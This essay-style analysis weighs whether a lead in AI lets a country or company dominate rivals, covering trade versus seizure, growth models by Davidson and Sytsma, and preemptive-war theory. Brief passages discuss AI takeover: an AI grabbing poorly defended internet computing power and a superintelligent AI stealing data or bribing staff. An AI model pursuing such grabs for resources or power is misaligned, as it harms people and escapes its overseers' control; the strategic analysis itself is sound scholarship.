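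Whether a leader gains more by trading with a rival or by seizing its industry depends mainly on how well the industry would run afterwards. Suppose the industry produces 100 a year, and trade with it is worth 20 a year to the leader. If the leader seizes the industry, runs it at 30% of its former output and spends 15 a year guarding it, the leader is left with 15 a year, which is 5 less than it gained from trade. Now suppose AI can do the work of the staff who fled, so output recovers to 90%. The leader is then left with 75 a year, which is 55 more than it gained from trade, and a war that cost 275 would pay for itself in five years. These figures are invented, and they leave out other countries, which might stop trading with a conqueror. But they suggest that trade beats seizure largely because captured industry runs badly, which better AI could change.

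Computers may already be an exception. Hanson's list of things that help one competitor pull far ahead included resources that cost much less to grab and defend than they are worth. In the comments in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that takes over all the poorly defended computing power on the internet and then defends it against other AIs. The AI would not need a workforce to make the machines useful, but their owners could still switch them off.

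States may attempt seizure even when it is unprofitable. In 1910 the British writer Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* that conquest could no longer enrich the conqueror, because modern economies depended so much on one another. Britain and Germany went to war four years later, even though each was an important customer of the other.

### More power than everyone else combined

According to Kokotajlo, Grace and Christiano are among those who have claimed that a takeover requires more power than the rest of the world combined. On this view, a party must start out very large, as the United States or China would, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. Kokotajlo's essay on the conquistadors disputes the claim, and his short talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* calls it a simplistic model of how military takeovers work.

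Grace and Christiano are more careful in their own writing. In her notes on Bostrom, Grace reported a version of the claim only as other people's view. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) expects AI systems to eventually do most of the world's cognitive labour. She argues that a long period beforehand, with AI playing a smaller part, would probably prevent a sudden catastrophe and give people a better chance of controlling a slow grab for power. Her argument concerns how much time people have to react and sets no threshold for conquest.

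Christiano came closer to the claim. His 10,000-fold estimate was for what a small team would need to outcompete everyone else, and he told Kokotajlo that any project with more compute than all others combined would already account for a large part of the world's spending. He would call such a project a coalition of states. But he allowed that a major nation could gain a decisive advantage and did not say it would first have to outweigh everyone else, so the strict rule seems to be Kokotajlo's simplification.

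A power with less than half of the world's resources could still take over the rest, because the others may not unite. Suppose that one power has 30% of the world's resources and seven others have 10% each. If it defeats two of them and can use everything they had, it reaches 50%, and a third victory takes it to 60%. If four of the others unite at the first attack, they have 40% against its 30%. How quickly the others form an alliance therefore matters a great deal, because an attacker that can exploit what it captures may pass 50% during the takeover. Cortés and Pizarro won partly because their opponents did not unite.

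### How a plan to dominate can start a conflict

Hanson also objected to talk of decisive leads in *Total Tech Wars*, a post from November 2008. Every new technology leaves some people worse off, so anyone can describe its arrival as a war. He explained that believing in a winner-take-all contest can bring about what he called a total war, in which each side stops sharing technology with the enemy, tolerates less dissent at home and puts everything into winning. Firms in peacetime let themselves depend on suppliers because they expect other firms to do the same and courts to protect their property. If enough firms stop expecting this, they will cut the ties that keep leads small.

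He also noted that a large technological change makes the outcome of any contest less certain, which helps whoever is behind. A state that is ahead may therefore reduce its chances of staying there by turning the contest into an all-out race. Governments have a poor record of choosing such races, since they tend to overestimate both first-mover advantages and the harm done when somebody else leads. Grace (2026) similarly argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that those now competing to build AI are plainly racing, but that going fast is not clearly good for them, even on selfish grounds.

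Hanson gave his most direct warning in the comments on a later post. He compared an AI project to a person about to step on an ant. If the person shows that intention and badly underestimates what the ant can do in return, the person may get hurt. He thought that if new AIs could not take over easily, projects that announced a plan to take over could cause serious and harmful conflict. Yudkowsky objected that writing a computer program is hardly a declaration of war, and that he cooperated with the world every time he shopped at a supermarket. That is a fair complaint about the phrase "total war", but a rival government would care more about the announced plan than about its author's everyday cooperation.

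Hanson did not rule out a takeover, and said he might well join Yudkowsky's side if he accepted his assumptions. In *Stuck In Throat*, written the day after *Total Tech Wars*, he agreed that if nobody could prevent others from building the kind of AI Yudkowsky described, the only reasonable strategy was to be first with one whose aims were known and good. He found the speed hardest to believe. Yudkowsky's AI might double its abilities in an hour, far faster than past trends suggested and too fast for any rival team to respond. Hanson also asked whether its creators could slow it down near human level to see what it wanted. The post barely mentions trade. If an AI improved that fast, the gains from specialisation would probably come too slowly to matter.

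Trade might also keep AIs level with one another but not with people, as in the joint takeover Yudkowsky imagined. He argued that people could not share in the AIs' improvements without very advanced technology for upgrading their own brains.

The theory of comparative advantage shows that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, but it does not guarantee that the weaker one will earn enough to live on. If an AI can do a day of someone's work for two dollars' worth of electricity and chips, an employer has little reason to pay that person more. Both sides might still gain from trading at that wage, but the person could not survive on it. The weaker party might then have to rely on property, law or its rivals' goodwill.

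### Why extra compute may buy less and less

Hanson's argument concerns whole economies, but Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) reach a similar conclusion about individual AI models in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They compare a leader that spends more on training every year with a "meek" developer that spends $1,000 each time it trains a model.

Their measure of quality is loss, which shows how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. They take the relation between loss L and training compute C from earlier research on language models:

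L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7, because human writing is never fully predictable. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above that floor, so the first brings a large improvement and each later one brings less.

Each year, better hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms make each unit of computation 2.8 times as effective. The leader also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 a year. The third column below follows from these assumptions. The fourth uses the same equations but assumes that the leader keeps all the new algorithms secret, so only the hardware improves for the meek developer.

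| Years after both spend $1,000 | Leader's spending relative to meek developer's | Gap in loss, algorithms shared | Gap in loss, algorithms secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 46 times | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 5 | about 580 times | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| 10 | about 340,000 times | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 15 | about 200 million times | 0.03 | 0.39 |

With shared algorithms, the gap peaks after a little over three years and then closes, even though the difference in spending keeps growing. With an older estimate of how loss falls with compute, the peak comes after about ten years. If the algorithms stay secret, the gap after ten years is more than five times as large. The meek developer's success therefore depends heavily on imitation, which the paper assumes is complete and immediate.

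People who only want to run a good model catch up sooner, because the price of a given level of performance has been falling at least ninefold a year. Gundlach and colleagues compared models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens (short pieces of text) with the best available at any price, and found that their test scores had moved much closer together. The evidence on training was much weaker, because they had to use model size as a rough stand-in for training compute. On that measure, the gap looked constant or possibly growing.

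A small gap in loss can also mean a large gap in usefulness. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 95%, the first completes a 50-step task 61% of the time and the second only 8%. Gundlach and colleagues find that the leader's advantage lasts longer as tasks need more steps. They are unsure whether their result holds for models that learn from their own trials or from data that other models generate, since such models may acquire skills they would not learn from human text.

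Their other main doubt, which matters more for the question of capture, is about contests. A player wins a contest by finding situations that the opponent handles badly, so a very small difference in average quality may decide the outcome. They cite work on board games in which players with ever more compute might keep pulling away from their rivals. War and breaking into a defended computer system are both contests of this sort. The paper gives good reason to expect cheap models to write a decent report, but much less reason to expect them to keep out an attacker with the best model.

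It also compares one model with another and leaves out how many copies each side can run. A leader with a hundred times its rival's compute can run a hundred times as many copies of the same model. The peak advantage in the table may also be enough for a leader that acts before it shrinks. Gundlach and colleagues call the years of large advantage a "governance window", in which trusted organisations could learn to make powerful models safe before everyone has them. They warn that small groups could also use those years to accumulate power.

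### Slow adoption

A better model does little for an economy until people reorganise their work around it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make this their central argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products with them and getting people to adopt those products. Adoption can go only as fast as people, organisations and laws change. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because their owners first had to redesign buildings and working methods arranged around steam engines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

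If businesses adopt AI slowly, a lead of a few months in the laboratory would add little to a country's economic output, and rivals would have plenty of time to catch up. But the leader can use a new model in its own research on the day it finishes training, without waiting for hospitals and insurance companies to adopt it. An intelligence agency might use one to attack a rival's networks almost as quickly. Slow adoption is therefore a stronger argument against the leader gaining economic dominance than against it attacking through software.

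Narayanan and Kapoor have since accepted an important limit to their view. They wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with Kokotajlo and others who had written *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, but that strong AGI would not be one if someone developed and deployed it in the near future. They still disagree, mostly about how soon it might come.

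### Which links AI could replace

Hanson treated autarky as physically possible and asked whether its benefits would ever exceed its costs. AI could change the answer by providing what a leader now gets from others. Outside researchers and software suppliers are probably the easiest to replace, because their work already arrives as text and code. Replacing factory workers would also take capable robots. Foreign mines and specialised machine makers such as ASML would be harder still to replace, because thinking alone cannot produce a missing ore or the results of years of experiments. A leader would also need fewer foreign customers, because it would sell abroad only to pay for things it could not make.

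One of Hanson's forecasts should make his readers cautious. He expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone built a single program that could pass for a human in conversation. He thought useful programs would stay narrow and depend on their surroundings, while people supplied the general knowledge. Large language models are single programs with very broad knowledge, so at least one of the ideas he called dreams of autarky has partly come true.

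Still, automation does not have to end trade. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky argued that factories would gradually need fewer people until some needed none. Hanson agreed about the trend but replied that different groups might each automate one part of production and ship the results to one another. Yudkowsky pointed out that computers did most of their own calculations, even though sending the work to distant specialised machines would cost almost nothing. That example now supports Hanson, because most people who use AI send their requests to distant data centres full of specialised chips.

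The last few suppliers that a leader still depends on may matter most. If a single foreign firm makes a part that every chip plant needs, that firm's government can stop new chip production by cutting off deliveries. But chips already in use would keep working, so the leader only needs its stocks to last until it has learned to make the part or has beaten whoever supplies it.

Suppose the leader's chips will last five years. If it can replace the supplier in two years, an embargo would come too late to stop it, but if replacement takes ten, the supplier still has strong leverage. AI that speeds up engineering would help the leader replace the supplier sooner, and a larger stockpile would give it more time to do so. A supplier that wants to use this leverage would therefore have to stop deliveries early, probably before it had any proof that the leader meant to break away.

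## The case that a leader could outgrow its rivals without attacking them

A leader that no longer depended on foreign suppliers might not need to attack or rob anyone, because it could grow until every other economy was tiny beside its own. Tom Davidson explored this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, an August 2025 essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He described his conclusions as lightly held, and he considered only the economics, not whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

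### How a constant lag becomes a growing gap

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative size stays the same, so an American economy eight times the size of Britain's remains eight times the size. Davidson first argues that AGI could end this pattern. A rich country can buy more machines today, but it cannot buy more workers. If AI and robots could do all work, a country could use its output to buy more labour, which would produce more output, and growth would speed up as the economy got larger. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

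In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to output Y, so output rises by kY² a year. The solution is

Y = 1/(k(T − t)),

where T is the date at which the curve would reach infinity. This is the same curve as the one for accelerating AI capability, so a leader whose follower lags by L years is again ahead by a factor of 1 + L/(T − t), which grows without limit as t approaches T. Here a difference in size is enough to create the lag, because a larger economy has an earlier T. Suppose that the leader starts with an output of 60 and grows at 6% a year, while the follower starts with 40 and grows at 4%. The leader's T is then 16.7 years away and the follower's is 25, a lag of 8.3 years.

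| Years from the start | Time the leader needs to double again | Leader ahead by | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 years | 1.5 times | 60% |
| 10 | 3.3 years | 2.25 times | 69% |
| 15 | 10 months | 6 times | 86% |
| 16 | 4 months | 13.5 times | 93% |
| 16.5 | 1 month | 51 times | 98% |

After 16.5 years the follower produces almost three times as much as it did at the start, but the leader produces a hundred times as much.

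When a rival trails by a fixed number of years, any speedup in growth makes the leader larger relative to it, even if the growth curve never reaches infinity. Davidson gives the example of a leader whose economy is 50% larger, which puts it 14 years ahead at today's 3% growth. If both economies eventually double every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings, making the leader's economy 128 times as large as its rival's. But that pace would have to last about 14 years for the leader to gain the full advantage.

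How fast growth could get depends partly on how long each round of the feedback takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), a mathematical study of AI that improves AI, shows that a growth curve can reach infinity only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Ord expects an explosion to stop accelerating once the time cannot get any shorter. For an economy, a round is roughly the time a set of factories and robots needs to build another set. If that never falls below a year, a leader two years ahead will end up about four times as large as its follower, a big advantage but far from 99% of world output.

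Curves of this kind have also misled people. According to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to one to two thousand years of world population data in 1960, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and population growth had started to slow within about a decade of their paper, largely because people chose to have fewer children. Robots would not make that choice, so Davidson's feedback would not fail in the same way, but it could still run short of energy, materials or good ideas.

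### Why the leader would need half of the world's output

If size determines growth, countries that trade with one another grow like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading while everyone else continued, the other three quarters would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc must produce more than half of the world's output before it can outgrow the rest.

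He suggests that a lead in AI could achieve this. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now about 1 to 3, and an eightfold rise would make it 8 to 3, giving America 73% of the total. The same rise in China's ratio would give it two thirds. But a very small share is much easier to multiply by eight, and Britain still needed four centuries and an empire to do it. Even in 1900, the rest of the world produced 92% of output.

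Inventing a technology first may not be enough either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that past technological revolutions favoured the great powers that spread new technology widely through their economies, whether or not they had invented it. If adoption is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a country with the best AI laboratories might still not reach half of world output.

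A bloc could start closer to the threshold. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5% of world output. Without Canada, their share would fall below half. Members might also fear that some of them would later outgrow the rest. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could reassure them, and a single country would not have this problem, because its government could stop one region from abandoning another.

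Cutting off trade would sharply reduce output, since no country can make everything it needs. Davidson imagines a sudden break that reduces every country's output to a third, so each keeps the same share of the world total. An economy that doubles every year would recover from such a loss in about 19 months, whereas at today's growth rate recovery would take almost half a century. But assuming equal losses favors the leader. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two thirds of its production and the others lost only half of theirs, the two sides would produce the same amount. Davidson considers a gradual separation, in which the leader's output never falls, more plausible.

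### Whether the leader could keep its technology to itself

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that technology spreads. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting methods that others had already worked out. He thinks OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems much easier to build, because it included a graph of how performance rose with the computing power used to answer. Buyers can also distil a model they pay to use, and they can take apart any robot or chip they get hold of.

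The leader's own companies would probably spread the technology too. AI provides mental work, and most of the factories, workers and raw materials that would make it valuable are in other countries. Davidson imagines American AI telling German workers how to build better robots with German machines. If several American firms competed for the business, the German companies might keep most of the profit, and the new robots would be in Germany, where they could build more. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid sales that make America richer.

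Britain tried something like this during the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo noted in 2019 that it passed laws to keep its new technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and know-how. He thought an AI project would leak much less than a whole economy. That is plausible for a secret research programme, but a country that wants to produce most of the world's output has to use its technology in many places, which would probably make leaks harder to prevent.

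Slowing the spread would help a leader less than it might seem. The economist Li Gan modelled a leader and a follower in a study of agreements to pause AI. In Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower advances through its own research and also closes a fixed share of the gap by copying each month. If the leader advances steadily at speed v, the follower's own research runs at speed a, and copying closes a share δ of the gap, the gap settles at

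(v − a)/δ.

Halving δ doubles this gap, but the gap grows forever only if the leader's speed advantage keeps increasing or copying keeps getting harder. In Gan's main example, δ is 10.6% a month, and at that rate copying alone would halve a gap in six and a half months. He derived the 10.6% by assuming a six-month lag and twelve months to catch a leader that stops, not by measuring real copying.

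Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He does not know whether any country would make that effort. He thinks the most likely candidate is a group of allies that extends today's chip export controls to keep authoritarian states behind. A small group that had seized power with the help of obedient AI might also do it, since it could block profitable sales without persuading voters or companies.

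### Kokotajlo's objection

In the discussion under the essay, Kokotajlo argued that outgrowing the world would be much easier than this. He repeated that copying would stay at a human pace while AI-driven research ran perhaps 100 times faster, so a product would be obsolete by the time a rival had copied it. He added that spies would have nobody left to recruit once AI had replaced the people who knew the secrets. He thought even a country as small as Israel could outgrow everyone else with a lead of months or years in an intelligence explosion, if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

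Davidson replied that copying is a form of design in which the designer begins with clues, so AI that speeds up invention should speed up copying about as much. Kokotajlo had been picturing advanced AI competing with unaided people, while Davidson expected other countries to buy or build capable AI of their own. But Davidson agreed that a follower could well copy too slowly in an explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027*. He estimated that a six-month lead might then be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, who would also be far smarter and think four times as fast.

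They still disagreed about what would happen next. Davidson expected the software explosion to stall and followers to have equally good AI soon afterward. If factories and robots then took years to multiply, the followers would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expected industrial growth to overlap with the software explosion and to be so fast that the leader would produce more than half of the world's useful output before its rivals caught up. He also doubted that a leader would leave its rivals alone while they caught up.

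Suppose a country has a six-month lead, during which the rest of the world's output stays constant. By a rough calculation, a country that starts with 25% of world output would have to triple its output to reach half, so its industry would have to double about every four months. One that starts with 5% would have to grow 19-fold, doubling about every six weeks. Davidson guessed that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AGI. At that rate, the larger country would go from 25% to only 32% in six months. Kokotajlo's conclusion therefore depends on industry growing several times as fast as Davidson expects. Kokotajlo also noted that the United States has more than ten times as much compute as Israel and would probably catch up with it fairly soon.

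Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. Davidson thought the company could demand a large share of the profits from any better machines, because it could wait six months and deal with the second-place AI developer if the leader offered too little. Kokotajlo suggested that a superintelligent AI could steal ASML's data, buy the company, bribe its staff or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson answered that much of ASML's knowledge is in people's heads or on machines with no internet connection, and that replacing its factories would take many months because they were built from many years of its suppliers' output. If the leader needs theft or bribery, it is capturing a rival's productive capacity rather than growing peacefully.

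### Sunlight and other unclaimed resources

Davidson's second argument is that a country could get ahead by taking things nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that collected most of the rest would have vastly more energy than all the others combined.

This might only preserve existing shares. A country with 60% of world output might be able to collect only 60% of the new energy, especially if other countries saw what was at stake. The leader would gain a larger share only if an early start let it keep them from collecting theirs, and Davidson leaves open whether an early start would do that.

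Even with unchanged shares, a temporary lead could become permanent. Suppose a country reaches 90% of world output through better technology. Its share would fall as technology neared its limits, because the leader would slow down and the others would catch up. But if it had taken 90% of the sun's energy by then, the others could match its technology and still have only a tenth of the energy. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming territory in space, though lawyers disagree about whether it also forbids them from taking resources there. Even if taking them is legal, a leader that excluded everyone else would be harder to describe as peaceful.

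### One company against the world

The last part of Forethought's essay is about a single company. A company can refuse harmful trades more easily than a country can, because it has one management and can keep its technology inside the firm. But it starts with very few of the world's factories and machines. Davidson estimates that the world's physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. A company that bought $1 trillion of it and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months, compared with about $1.7 trillion if it doubled once a year.

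He later decided that the relevant moment was after the software explosion, when the company's AI would be much better at designing robots, and he raised his estimate of the company's chances. In the discussion he described a more likely version, in which the company has a six-month lead and $250 billion of capital. It would then need almost 11 doublings in six months, or about one every 17 days, and he still thought it would probably fail. The company would also need the government not to intervene while it built an industry that could supply an army.

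### RAND's model of a widening gap

Davidson's essay treats output as a single quantity, but Sytsma's model for RAND divides a leader's advantage over one follower into four gaps, so it can show which gaps widen the others. The gaps are in technology (how good each side's AI is), deployment (how widely each economy uses AI), hardware (how much AI each side can physically run) and capital (ordinary machines and buildings). Sytsma measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. Zero means the sides are level, 0.7 means the leader is ahead by a factor of two, and 4.6 means a factor of 100.

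At the start, the leader enjoys a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which outside causes push its technology, deployment and hardware ahead. Once this fades, the gaps change each year as follows:

- **Technology:** a × the technology gap + β × the usable deployment gap. The number a is technology's feedback on itself. If it is negative, the follower catches up through copying and other kinds of diffusion. If it is positive, better AI improves AI faster than the follower can copy it. The β term represents what a developer learns from having its AI in wide use.
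- **Deployment:** b × the deployment gap + ρ × the technology gap, minus a penalty when deployment runs ahead of hardware. Here b is always negative, because followers adopt AI too, and ρ measures how much better technology encourages use.
- **Hardware:** c × the hardware gap + μ × the income gap. Again c is negative, and μ represents the extra income that the leader spends on chips and data centres.
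- **Income:** 0.3 × the capital gap + 0.7 × the technology and usable deployment gaps added together. Capital either adjusts at once or follows income slowly.

The usable deployment gap is the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps, since a country cannot run AI for which it has no chips. When hardware is plentiful, the gaps shrink only if a + b is negative and

ab > βρ.

The gaps close when ab is greater than βρ. The product ab represents the two forces that help the follower, and βρ represents the loop that helps the leader, in which wider use improves the technology and better technology leads to wider use. Sytsma calls this loop a development flywheel. If a and b are both −0.2, ab is 0.04. When β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01 and the gaps close. When both are 0.3, βρ is 0.09 and the gaps widen, even though each would close on its own. If a is positive and b is still negative, ab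 is negative and the gaps always widen.

When hardware is scarce, wider use has to wait for more chips. If a is negative, the gaps then widen when

βμ > a(c + μ).

With a at −0.2, c at −0.25 and μ at 0.05, β would have to exceed 0.8. If the leader reinvests twice as much, so that μ is 0.1, β only has to exceed 0.3. A shortage of chips therefore slows the leader at first but can protect it later, when its higher income buys chips that the follower cannot afford. Sytsma's highest value of μ corresponds to putting about 10% of GDP a year into AI infrastructure, which he compares to wartime mobilisation. Slow investment in ordinary capital delays the widening of the income gap, but when hardware is plentiful it cannot make the gap narrow instead.

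### How often the gap reached a hundredfold

Nobody knows the true values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges and counted how many produced a hundredfold income gap within 20 years. If the leader and follower start with equal incomes, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that gap.

| Head start | Capital adjusts | Gaps close | Gaps widen, under a hundredfold | Hundredfold or more |
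|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | slowly | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | slowly | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

With the 6- and 12-month head starts included, gaps closed in 20% to 24% of runs and reached a hundredfold in 39% to 62%. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often gaps closed. In runs where the gap widened but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader's income was on average only about 30% above the follower's after 20 years.

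Of the runs that reached a hundredfold, 96% had a positive value of *a*, which Sytsma treats as an intelligence explosion. In a summary of the study, Sytsma says these runs took a median of about 10 years, and some took only three. The other 82 took about 14.5 years. Almost all of them relied on reinvestment in hardware, and only two relied on the development flywheel alone.

These percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for *a*, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which puts it above zero in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs (62.5%). Those runs assume an intelligence explosion from the outset, so gaps must widen in them. The gap reached a hundredfold in 1,942 of them (about 78%). Of the remaining 1,500 or so runs, 82 reached a hundredfold gap (about 5%), and gaps closed in more than half.

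The headline result mostly reflects how often the simulations assume an explosion, and readers can substitute their own probability. Someone who accepts all of Sytsma's other ranges but gives an explosion a 10% chance should expect a hundredfold gap in about 13% of cases. With a 90% chance of an explosion, that figure rises to about 70%.

The upper limit of 0.50 also depends on guesses. Sytsma starts from software progress of about 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale, which is a doubling every six months, and supposes that automated research makes it four times as fast. He then assumes that half of this progress matters for the wider economy and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after the follower copies what it can. Multiplying the extra progress by these fractions gives about 0.53, which he rounds down. If the leader kept only a tenth of the speed-up, the limit would be about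 0.21. Davidson and Kokotajlo were in effect arguing about how much of the speed-up the leader keeps.

It is also uncertain whether better AI would speed up AI research enough for growth to accelerate. In a standard model that Ord describes, doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Twice as many researchers produce less than twice as much, because they duplicate some of one another's work, and new ideas get harder to find. Growth speeds up only if the gain from extra researchers outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that developers have already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicate text from training data.

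### Whether the follower could stop it

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies it needs to expand. In "ecosystem containment", the follower persuades other countries to use standards, purchasing rules and access limits to keep the leader's AI out of their markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20 in runs that would otherwise have reached one.

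| Policy begun at a fivefold gap | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial fails against most explosions because Sytsma assumes that even the strong version lowers the parameter a by only 0.06. An explosive value of 0.25 therefore falls to 0.19, and the gap keeps widening. Denial would do better if it could slow the leader's research much more. Where strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with an explosion and 6.9 years without one. The 92.8% figure is also imprecise, because it comes from only about 80 runs.

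Acting earlier helped most in the explosive cases, where strong denial that began well before the gap reached fivefold prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps. But a follower can do this only while the leader still depends on supplies that the follower or its friends control.

Sytsma presents the model as a way to study these mechanisms, not as a forecast. It has only two sides, so third countries cannot form alliances against the leader or sell to both. It also leaves out war and assumes that AI does what its owners want, which rules out losing control of the AI. The strength of each feedback stays fixed for 20 years. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap grew, the gap could stabilize at a very large size instead of widening forever. Even a hundredfold income gap would not amount to control over the rival. The American economy is already far more than a hundred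 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate what North Korea's nuclear-armed government does.

### What capture would add

A leader that also seized its rival's assets would gain very different amounts in the two models. In Davidson's model, the larger side grows faster, so a seizure could decide the outcome when the leader has close to half of world output. Suppose the leader has 45% and the other countries trade as a bloc with 55%. The bloc will outgrow the leader. But if the leader takes over some of the bloc's industries, worth 10% of world output, and keeps them running, it will have 55% and will outgrow the bloc.

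In Sytsma's model, a single seizure widens the gaps without changing the feedbacks. If the gaps were closing by 20% a year, the extra advantage would halve about every three and a half years. If they were already widening, the seizure would only bring forward gaps that would have opened anyway. If the leader was short of chips, captured hardware would also let it use its AI more widely and learn more from that use, so the gaps might start to widen where the shortage had prevented it. They would keep widening only until the leader's deployment outgrew the captured chips, unless its higher income had paid for more by then.

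## The case that rivals would sabotage or strike before the lead became decisive

Davidson's essay and Sytsma's model both leave out war, so a country that falls behind can only copy, trade or withhold supplies. A real government that expects a rival to be able to dictate to it in a few years may also attack while it still has a fair chance of winning, or sabotage the project that would make the rival's lead decisive.

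### Why a weakening state may attack first

War destroys things both sides want, so some division of what they are disputing would usually leave both better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions and asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach them. He found two main reasons. Each side may have private information about its own strength and resolve, and a motive to misrepresent it. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which both can see a good settlement but one cannot trust the other to keep to it.

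In a simple example, two states dispute a prize worth 1, and a war would do 0.2 of damage to each. The weaker state currently has an even chance of winning the whole prize, so fighting now is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to it. Fighting is worth the same to its rival, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives the weaker state between 0.3 and 0.7.

Suppose the leader is about to acquire a technology that will cut the weaker state's chance of winning a war to 0.1. War would then be worth 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 to the weaker state, so it would do better to give up the prize without a fight, and the leader could take everything. The leader may sincerely promise the weaker state 0.4 for ever, but once it has the technology it can gain that 0.4 by breaking its word, and no court can stop it. The weaker state can therefore expect 0.3 from a war today and nothing if it waits, so it attacks, although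 both sides would have preferred the promised division.

Robert Powell, another political scientist, showed that a shift in power can cause war in this way even if neither side has any secrets. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies his and Fearon's work to AI. The speed of the shift matters a great deal because the leader can make concessions only before the technology arrives. If the two states will enjoy 40% of the prize's value before then, the leader can give all of that 40% to the weaker state, which then has no reason to fight. If they will enjoy only 10% before then, the leader can offer at most 10%, which is less than the 30% the weaker state expects from war. An intelligence explosion would leave very little time for such concessions.

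The example also assumes that the weaker state is sure of what is coming. Patell and Guest point out that a government might doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it against them. Suppose the weaker state keeps half of the prize if its fears are wrong. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × (1 − q), where q is the chance that the leader both gains the advantage and exploits it. War is better only if q is above 40%. A government that gave each of the three steps a 70% chance would put q at about 34% and would wait.

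Making war more damaging has a similar effect. If fighting would do 0.6 of damage to the weaker state, perhaps because its rival has nuclear weapons, a war today is worth −0.1 to it, so it has no reason to start one even if it is certain to be defeated later. But governments may not weigh their own survival like any other prize. Patell and Guest think some might accept a risk of nuclear war to avoid losing their sovereignty.

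### Promises that a rival could believe

A leader could try to solve the commitment problem by giving itself reasons to keep its word. Patell and Guest discuss how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would never "trample" them, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The simplest step is a public promise, since a government that breaks one damages its reputation. In the example above, that damage would have to exceed 0.4 for the leader to keep its promise. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary reputational damage would be nearly that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a hostile country, especially if the United States gained from it. Other states usually punish a cheat in later dealings, but a country with a decisive advantage would have little to fear from such punishment.

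A rival that trusts the current president still has to guess what the next one will want, and what the current one will want after gaining more power than any leader has ever had.

Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps after which the United States would find it difficult or impossible to trample anyone. These are much harder to arrange, and some depend on technology that does not exist. Less ambitious measures include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how models behave. They think it would be difficult to reassure a rival that was certain the United States would get the advantage. If the rival was uncertain, which is more realistic, modest reassurance might be enough to keep it from becoming afraid enough to attack, and would need to last only until the rival caught up.

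A rival may not believe that a government's promises cover its companies. Patell and Guest cite research on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed human players at the board game Go. The research found that Chinese military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power.

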